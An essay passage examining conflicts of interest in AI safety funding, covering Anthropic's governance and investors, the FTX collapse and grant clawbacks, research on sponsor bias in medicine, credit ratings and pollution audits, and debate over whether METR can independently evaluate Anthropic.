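These links gave the movement's institutions a much stronger presence in Anthropic's governance than their shares did, but the links have since weakened. Christiano and Matheny left the Trust within a year, and Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, joined it in 2025. Shah is now its chair. Anthropic's directors include Reed Hastings of Netflix, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, none of whom made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026),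 by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, judged that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and together with the founders they would also have a legal way to overrule the Trust.

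The Trust's position should strengthen as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share disappears, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. For now, the Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing a fully independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

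### Protecting a mission or wanting growth

The case for having sympathetic investors is strongest for Anthropic's first two years. They supplied most of its money when it had few other backers, and Tallinn pushed for a director he trusted. Founders who did not depend on ordinary venture capital also had more freedom to adopt unusual rules. The prospectus warns shareholders that those rules may lead to decisions that hurt them financially. A lead investor interested only in returns might have objected to the rules in 2021, when its objections could have carried weight.

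Critics answer that the company has pursued growth anyway. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed examples in 2026, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei listed costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety. He said it had kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while it built safeguards against hacking, and that its biology filters were so strict that competitors sometimes used their own looser ones as a selling point.

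Amodei also defended growth as part of the mission. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and he thinks it works far better if that company is at the frontier. If he is sincere, Anthropic would have sought growth even without profit-minded investors, so its expansion is weak evidence about what its early backers wanted or whether their money changed its course.

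The backers' own conduct is more informative. In 2023 Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he urged governments to cap the computing power used in training. In December 2026, with billions of dollars at stake, he told the BBC that the process of AI systems helping to build better AI "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making that process the core of Anthropic's business plan. Moskovitz has written publicly that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control.

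A moratorium might cost Tallinn less than it first appears, because he would let companies keep using their current models, and some critics suspect that rules on AI mainly protect the leading developers. But a shareholder who cared most about the share price would be unlikely to campaign against the company's plan for growth. Both men's statements count against the claim that owning shares has kept them silent.

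Wei Dai worried about a subtler kind of bias, which public dissent does not rule out. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He had unusually good access and may have judged accurately, or being a shareholder may have made this easier for him to believe. We cannot tell which from his remarks or from his public support for a pause, because someone can favour slowing every lab and still judge one of them too kindly.

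These investors may once have helped protect Anthropic's mission, but their votes now add almost nothing to that protection. Selling their shares would end their financial interest in the company and turn paper gains into grants. The main argument for keeping the shares is that they may rise further and pay for more grants later, but this is the same interest in growth that critics worry about. Tallinn may have to wait until November 2027 to sell freely, and so may the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares, if it owns more than 0.5%.

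## What happened to grantees when FTX collapsed?

The crypto exchange FTX became a major source of money for AI safety in 2022 and went bankrupt that November. Its grantees lost the money it had promised them, and many also faced demands to return money they had already received. Suppose a group had spent a $1 million grant and was expecting another $1 million. It would be $1 million short if its donor stopped giving, but $2 million short if the donor went bankrupt and creditors also recovered the first grant.

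### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's company, created the Future Fund in early 2022. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* says the fund made grants and investments to support ambitious projects. ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022) reported that the fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion.

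The fund gave out money quickly, partly through regranting. In June 2022 it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors had chosen 168 of these, worth about $31 million in total and roughly $185,000 on average, but all of that money came from FTX.

The New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. The total almost certainly includes the $500 million FTX paid for shares in Anthropic, which would leave about $30 million for all the other organisations.

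Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was an unpaid adviser. Both were also trustees of Effective Ventures, which by November 2022 hosted about a dozen projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, BlueDot Impact and Longview Philanthropy. Fortune (2022) reported that $15 million of the fund's money went to Longview, whose website listed both men as advisers. They had a clear conflict of interest because they held roles at the funder, the host charity and the grantee.

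### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's team resigned as the company failed. They said they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, but nobody knew whether any money would be left to pay it.

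Some groups had already spent money that FTX had promised but never paid. Several projects at Effective Ventures had in effect spent the charity's general funds, which it had not yet assigned to any of them. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024), Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the charity's American arm in January 2023, described this as an embarrassing example of its weak finances.

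Early advice to grantees was mostly to wait. *Clawbacks*, a forum post, urged them not to spend the money they had yet. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the law in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), but could not advise individual grantees because Open Philanthropy was the lawyer's only client. The post warned that the process would take years, and acknowledged that some people needed to know sooner whether they could pay their rent.

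People also debated whether it was morally right to return the money voluntarily. On 12 November Eliezer Yudkowsky urged people not to harm themselves by returning money for work they had already done. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued that recipients should help the estate recover funds, though its author later added a warning that the advice was probably very bad legally. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a group can return unspent money without taking back wages.

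Other funders could replace only some of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy opened an emergency application process for affected grantees, according to Longterm Wiki. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it also needed to work out how far to raise its bar for grants aimed at the long-term future. With FTX gone, the remaining money had to cover more applicants. A group that loses its donor can usually hope to find others, but this is much harder when dozens of groups lose the same donor in the same week.

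### How a clawback works

A clawback is a demand by a bankruptcy estate that recipients return money the bankrupt party paid them. The estate divides the recovered money among the creditors, who in FTX's case included the exchange's customers.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest. A fraudulent transfer claim covers the two years before the filing, so it could include everything the Future Fund ever paid. Despite its name, it does not require any wrongdoing by the recipient. The estate can win by showing that the bankrupt company meant to keep money from its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and received too little in return.

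A recipient who acted in good faith is protected only up to the value it gave in return. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the example of an honest buyer who pays $300,000 for a house worth $1 million. If the seller then goes bankrupt, the court can undo the sale, but the buyer keeps a $300,000 claim on the house. A charity normally gives its donor nothing that creditors could use, so good faith protects little or none of the grant, even if the charity spent all of it well. A commenter on the counsel's post suggested that FTX had received a better reputation in return for its grants, but that reputation had no value to FTX's customers by November.

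Congress created an exception for charitable gifts in 1998. According to the lawyers Payne and St. Amand, it protects gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger gifts if they fit the donor's usual giving. But the American Bankruptcy Institute reports a judge's ruling that the donor must be a natural person, and much of FTX's giving came from companies. The exception also does not cover gifts made with actual intent to defraud creditors.

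Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks the law on reclaiming gifts from charities is broken. He has said that judges who ruled against charities in such cases have called for change. Another forum user replied that if charities could always keep recent gifts, the owners of a failing business would have a reason to give its money away just before it collapsed. The user added that the charity had got some good out of the gift, while the victims had got nothing. This reply is convincing when the charity still has the money, but weaker when it has spent the money on salaries, because repayment then comes from new donors who had nothing to do with FTX.

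### Who paid what

FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, which summarises the findings of a court-appointed examiner. The lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would cost more than it would recover. The deadline for new suits passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains, except for recipients who had agreed to extend it.

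| Recipient | Money from FTX | Documented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (UK and US) | $26.8M in 2022 | Repaid an equal amount, announced December 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M in 2022 | Estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4M in 2022 | Estate sued in May 2024, then settled for $1.7M |
| GiveWell | $1.5M through another charity | Repaid $625,000 in May 2024 |
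| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M in 2022 | Returned the grant, minus costs, by 2024 |

The two Effective Ventures charities paid the FTX estate a total of $26,786,503, according to *EV updates* (2023). The UK charity paid about $4.25 million, so the American one paid about $22.54 million. In return, the estate dropped its claims to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. Effective Ventures said the money it paid had come either from FTX or from donors who supported this use.

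The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an easier decision because it had spent little of its grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required, but acknowledged that the question was harder for groups without those advantages. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also gave back everything it had received from FTX (*BERI returns all FTX funds*).

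Lightcone had neither advantage. Habryka wrote that it had spent almost all of its grants on the programmes FTX wanted to support, mostly Lightcone's offices and online forums. Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of what it had left, and the estate refused without a counter-offer. Habryka had also left some of the estate's letters unanswered on the advice of several lawyers, which he later thought was a mistake. The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), naming both Lightcone and its host, the Center for Applied Rationality.

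Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million, about 42% of what it had received from FTX, and spent roughly another 15% on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn and an organisation connected to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied the $1.7 million, partly as an advance. Tallinn would recover $1.29 million by paying only half of the next $2.58 million that SFF's recommenders awarded Lightcone. Lightcone survived the loss of FTX by owing part of its future income to Tallinn. By then it had also lost Good Ventures' support, and its annual spending had fallen from about $8 million to $3 million.

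A grantee can face a claim for money it has already passed on. GiveWell says that in May 2022 it passed the $1.5 million to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary that had sent it the money each repay half, less costs. GiveWell used its own unrestricted funds, so the charities did not have to return their grants.

Less is publicly known about the Center for AI Safety. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate wanted information about payments and any contracts. The request is not evidence that the centre had refused to repay or done anything wrong.

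FTX's customers did better than people expected in 2022, partly because the estate sold its Anthropic shares at a profit. But Fortune (2025) reported that the repayments used crypto prices from 11 November 2022, so customers didn't benefit from the later recovery in prices.

### The inquiry into Effective Ventures

The UK arm of Effective Ventures reported the collapse to its regulator, the Charity Commission, on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, which it set aside. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later and published its findings on 22 May 2024 in *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

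The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. They had excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about the bankruptcy, and both men resigned as trustees during the inquiry.

It was more critical of how the charity had worked before. Because two trustees also had roles at FTX's charities, it was unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. Until October 2022, weeks before FTX failed, trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest when they joined the board. The charity also did not follow some of its financial policies and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

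The Charity Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It could demand documents from the charity and from third parties, so this finding carries some weight. However, a charity that did not ask its trustees to declare their interests would have fewer records of how it handled them. The inquiry established that the conflict existed and that the safeguards were poor, but not that either man steered money improperly.

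### Could anyone have known?

Effective Ventures already had a policy for checking donors, but Robinson could not tell how much effort had gone into it. The charity now checks the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson thinks these checks would probably still have missed the fraud, because finding it would have taken at least an expert audit of FTX. The screening service that Effective Ventures uses relies mainly on legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it may reveal little about someone who has not yet been caught.

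Few charities could have demanded an audit of a company valued at $32 billion, but even without suspecting fraud, grantees could have seen that a young crypto exchange might fail. Projects that spent money they had only been promised could have waited until it arrived.

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried at Alameda Research, his trading firm, had begun warning senior effective altruists in 2018 that he was dishonest and negligent. MacAskill was among those they told. One former employee said MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side, though this account was second-hand. MacAskill declined to discuss the matter with the magazine while an investigation was under way. The former colleagues did not claim to have foreseen a fraud on this scale.

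That investigation, which Effective Ventures commissioned from the law firm Mintz, ended in September 2023. It involved dozens of interviews and tens of thousands of messages and documents. The legal fees for it and related work exceeded $750,000. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures has not published further details, saying that doing so could expose people's confidences and waive its legal privileges.

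The published finding therefore leaves open what leaders did with the warnings. Leaders who did not know about the theft may still have had good reasons to distrust the person who committed it. Robinson opposed a further public inquiry. He argued that the people with useful information had little reason to cooperate, and that an investigator would have to promise them anonymity, which would make the findings less convincing. Those are real obstacles, but he also led one of the organisations that such an inquiry would have examined. Without more evidence, the claim that leaders ignored clear warnings remains an allegation, although it is a serious one that several people have made.

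### What changed afterwards

Both boards of Effective Ventures turned over completely, and each charity hired its first chief executive. The new leaders required projects to keep a minimum reserve, limited when projects could spend money, and made board members formally report their conflicts of interest. When choosing new trustees, they gave more weight to experience of running organisations and less to philosophy and familiarity with effective altruism.

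The largest change was to close Effective Ventures, the shared host. In December 2023 it announced that all its projects would become independent or find other homes, because a legal claim arising from one project's donor could threaten them all. This shared risk had also led to restrictions on speech. In late 2022 staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX, and some restrictions continued after that. Robinson wrote that MacAskill might have wanted to say more, but that the legal risk would have fallen on projects that gained nothing from it. A hosted project could therefore lose some of its freedom to speak because of another project's sponsor.

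Housing projects in separate charities protects each from the others' debts, but it does not give any of them a second donor. Most of the field's money still comes through Coefficient Giving. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune from Facebook, so its grantees have much less reason to fear a clawback than FTX's did. Many would still struggle to replace the income if it stopped.

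## Does an interested sponsor change what researchers and auditors find?

Researchers have measured the influence of interested parties in medicine, finance and environmental regulation, and in each field findings tended to favour the interested party. The size of the effect varies widely, and much of it can arise without anyone falsifying data. There is far less evidence on AI, and nobody seems to have measured how movement donors affect the findings of AI safety research.

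### Drug trials and passive smoking

Drug companies fund many trials of their own products. Most trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with others. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that made this comparison. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

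Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of other trials found that a product worked, about 64% of company-sponsored trials would find the same. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. They had too little data to say whether company-sponsored trials also played down harms.

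The company trials did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader who checked only the trials' methods would have missed the bias.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a much larger difference in 1998, when they collected 106 review articles on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. About 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest, so the share was about seven times as high. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that industry-linked reviews were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion, but that figure is an odds ratio. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

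Those figures cannot show whether the industry changed its authors' minds or hired people who already agreed with it. In one case, internal documents show that Philip Morris influenced a consultant's published conclusions. Its executives feared that research on children's health would lead to smoke-free homes and workplaces, and a subsidiary looked for "independent" consultants to write about second-hand smoke. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares drafts of one consultant's article with the executives' comments and the published text. The early draft treated a baby's exposure to smoke after birth as a risk in its own right. After the executives commented, the published version called that risk less well established.

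### Where bias gets in

Bias can enter before a study begins, through the choice of question. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, rather than outcomes that matter to patients, such as heart attacks. About half of the trials had disclosed company funding, so the narrow question was not limited to company-funded trials. Doctors still could not learn which drug saved more lives from a trial that reported only surrogate outcomes, even if it was conducted honestly.

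A trial can also make a new drug look better by comparing it with a weak rival, or with a good one at too low a dose. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin and colleagues, 2003), an earlier review of 30 studies, gave inappropriate comparators as one explanation for the results that favoured sponsors. The other was publication bias, since company-funded research was less likely to be published.

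Publication bias can make a drug look better than an equally good rival, even if every published trial is accurate. Suppose chance makes each of the two drugs come out ahead in 10 of 20 trials. If independent researchers publish all 20, each drug wins half of the published trials. If the maker of one drug instead publishes the 10 trials its drug won and only 5 of the 10 it lost, its drug wins 10 of 15 published trials, or 67%, which is 1.33 times the true rate. That is slightly more than the difference Cochrane found in trial results.

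Authors then summarise what they found, and this step gives them the most freedom. Few of the passive-smoking reviews were systematic, so reviewers could largely decide which studies to include and how much weight to give each. A reviewer of a scattered literature can reach a preferred conclusion more easily than someone who must report whether patients in a trial recovered.

### Why an association is not proof

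Drug companies may get positive results more often partly because they test more promising drugs. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* described a comparison in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, against 50% of government-funded ones. But the industry trials tended to come later in a drug's development, after earlier tests had eliminated many failures, so some of the gap would exist even if every researcher were impartial.

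Newer figures have the same weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly. Companies may have interfered less when they had partners, or they may have sought partners for drugs they were less sure about.

The comparisons can also understate the effect. A trial without company funding may still have a lead researcher who consults for drug companies. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* found such ties in 68% of a sample of 195 drug trials from 2013. If these ties bias some of the supposedly independent trials in the same direction as company funding, the difference between the two groups shrinks.

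A better test holds the subject constant and changes only the sponsor. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, used the fact that different parties often test the same combination of psychiatric drugs. The maker of the first drug may sponsor one trial, while the maker of the second or an unrelated party sponsors another. According to Drug Discovery News, she gathered trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics from 1979 to 2015 and found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker or marketer sponsored the trial. The drugs were the same, so their quality cannot explain the difference. Oostrom found that publication bias was an important part of the explanation, and that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before they begin, may help to overcome it.

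### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid the American rating agencies until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between these dates by comparing both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

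While only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The increase lowered an issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

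The rise looks like bias, but Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, suggested that companies might tell an agency more once they have a contract with it, so the higher ratings could reflect good news that outsiders lacked. Bonsall found that the more optimistic ratings did predict higher future profits, and that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after issuers began paying them. Both explanations can be true, and neither study shows how much of the rise each accounts for.

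Another study of ratings is a closer parallel to a donor who owns shares in a lab. After Moody's became a separate public company in 2000, the investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it, and they also held large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied 9,550 new bonds from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's rated bonds from companies that mattered to its two big shareholders almost half a notch higher (a notch is the smallest step on the scale). When both agencies later made the same downgrade to such a bond, Moody's was 71 days slower.

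Kedia and colleagues tested other explanations. Moody's had not favoured the same companies before 2000, so the companies' own qualities are unlikely to explain the result. The higher ratings did not correspond to a lower expected risk of default, which counts against the explanation that Moody's had better information about these companies. The favour also grew with the size and length of the shareholders' investment. The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), found the same pattern using a third agency, Fitch, for comparison.

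Kedia and colleagues did not find instructions from either shareholder. The shareholders' holdings were public, and the companies had good reason to mention them when discussing a new bond. Kedia and colleagues also cite testimony that Moody's rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. An analyst could have worked out what would please the owners without being told, much as grantees try to anticipate what Coefficient Giving will think.

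### The Gujarat experiment

Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The court that set up the system in 1996 barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest auditor's licence. Yet auditors, officials and people at the plants told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

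Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to the reforms. The other 240 continued as before. For the plants in the reformed system, four things changed over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
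- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to those repeat readings earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants still under the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports. They found that auditors had been inventing results. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it. The invented readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

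| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The reforms had therefore not simply attracted more honest auditors.

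A separate survey six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

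This is unusually good evidence that an auditor's incentives cause false reports, because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. It does not show which reform made the reports more accurate. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also thought the reforms depended on each other. With central payment alone, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor or offered a bribe. This matters for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund.

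Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and expert rechecks in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, but the plants still pay for their audits.

### Evidence from AI and technology research

AI companies can influence outside research by controlling access as well as by funding it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies facing regulation control the data scientists need to study their products, and also fund much of that research. In many other fields, researchers can study a product without its maker's cooperation.

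The most detailed recent measurements concern research on social media, where most of the companies involved also build AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author with recent funding, employment or collaboration ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% mentioned a tie anywhere. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

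Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that about 80% of the articles had some connection to industry, after including editors and an estimate for anonymous reviewers. That figure measures contact rather than bias, since one paper written with a company employee can be enough to count. Their evidence on topics is more informative, because it shows that industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms behave. Companies would benefit from that pattern because it directs attention to users rather than products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed scientists' priorities or supported scientists whose priorities already suited them.

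Studies of AI research mostly count papers and citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers, reports that the industry-funded share grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Those papers were more widely cited and cited each other more. This shows that companies fund influential work, but not that the findings favour the companies.

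*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability for a product's errors. Strauss and colleagues attribute this gap partly to companies' reluctance to publicise problems that could hurt sales.

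Commercial interest is a plausible explanation, but the university figure was only 6%. Academics may neglect these subjects because they cannot get the data or follow the same fashions. Someone who thinks future AI could be catastrophic would also prioritise alignment, and movement donors pay for much the same work outside the companies. The pattern therefore fits commercial caution, a lack of data or a sincere view of the risks.

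Disclosure is poor in AI policy as well. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of a prominent AI policy paper's seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of other AI firms. A policymaker who knew of these ties might have weighed the paper's advice differently, though the ties do not refute its arguments.

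There is even less evidence on movement funders. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes effective altruism as heavily influencing AI safety's direction, but does not measure that influence. In the expert interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several participants worried about the neutrality of company research, and one suspected that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against work from traditional academia.

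One difficulty is finding a comparison group. Cochrane could compare company trials with thousands of others, but most AI safety nonprofits depend on the same few donors, so few similar groups have unconnected funding. Comparing them with university departments would mix the funder's effect with differences in training, methods and reasons for entering the field.

### What carries over to donors

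A lab that chooses an evaluator, pays it and can decline to rehire it is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant. Bonsall's argument about credit ratings also applies, because an evaluator on good terms with a lab may learn more about its models. The evaluator's report could then be both better informed and more lenient.

A donor who holds Anthropic shares through a foundation has less influence over any particular finding. The donor does not appoint Anthropic's evaluators, a single report is unlikely to decide whether a grant continues, and any profit on the shares goes to charity. But the Moody's study shows that indirect ties can still bias findings. Companies that Berkshire Hathaway had invested in received better ratings, even though Berkshire did not pay for individual ratings.

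The comparison with AI safety has limits. Moody's analysts could safely assume that Berkshire wanted its investments to do well. Grantees of Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz have heard both men criticise Anthropic's growth, so they cannot assume that leniency towards the company would please their funders. Researchers in other fields could also check a rating or an audit, for example against another agency's view of the same bond or a second sample from the same chimney. Nobody has an equivalent check on a judgement about whether a future model will be dangerous, so we cannot use effect sizes from those fields to estimate how biased AI safety findings are.

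Replacing a lab's money with a donor's may also reverse the bias rather than remove it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's investment position. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the effect. Investors who had bet against a company would want a harsh rating, and a donor who has spent years warning about AI is closer to their position.

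Such a donor could encourage alarm in the same ways that drug companies can encourage optimism. The donor might fund tests that look for deception but not studies of how often models behave well. Researchers might put a model in a contrived situation and compare it with an ideal assistant rather than a human employee. They might publish a striking failure but not an uneventful test, or describe a rare behaviour as a general tendency. There can be good reasons for each choice. Safety engineers look for failures on purpose, and one serious failure can matter more than many uneventful tests.

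Some direct evidence suggests that beliefs can bias findings, but it is disputed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The teams' results tended to match their members' views on immigration policy, although no sponsor was paying for a particular answer. A reply, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the figures but found that the association depended on a coding error. The evidence that beliefs bias findings is therefore much weaker than the evidence that money does, and neither paper tested people whose funder shared their beliefs.

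## Can an evaluator be independent of a lab that its funders partly own?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He proposed that every frontier lab host embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside the lab with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models and training methods were safe. Amodei cited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as an example, and said Anthropic would go first whether or not its competitors followed. Within four days several critics had argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it.

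### The charge

The most widely read attack came from the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026), in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos. Bass said he had audited Anthropic's finances, and he asked Congress to investigate. He argued that METR depends on the rising value of Anthropic's shares, through a chain that runs as follows:

1. Dustin Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the foundation Good Ventures.
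2. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.
3. Coefficient and other organisations that rely on Good Ventures pay for METR.
4. METR therefore cannot afford to publish findings that would hurt Anthropic.

Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The New York Post based its case on friendships and shared history rather than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) added that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

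### Following the money

Moskovitz's account supports the first link. But Bass exaggerated when he wrote that the shares make up the majority of Good Ventures' portfolio, since even the highest estimate of the stake puts them at about 43%. Good Ventures would still have billions of dollars to give away if Anthropic failed.

Alexander Berger fairly replied that Coefficient itself did not receive the shares, but this answers little of the charge, because Coefficient's budget depends on what Good Ventures can afford. A better defence is that Anthropic's shares were not yet trading publicly in September 2026, so the grants Good Ventures had made by then probably came from its other assets. Even so, a foundation can afford to spend its other money faster when its private shares have risen sharply in value.

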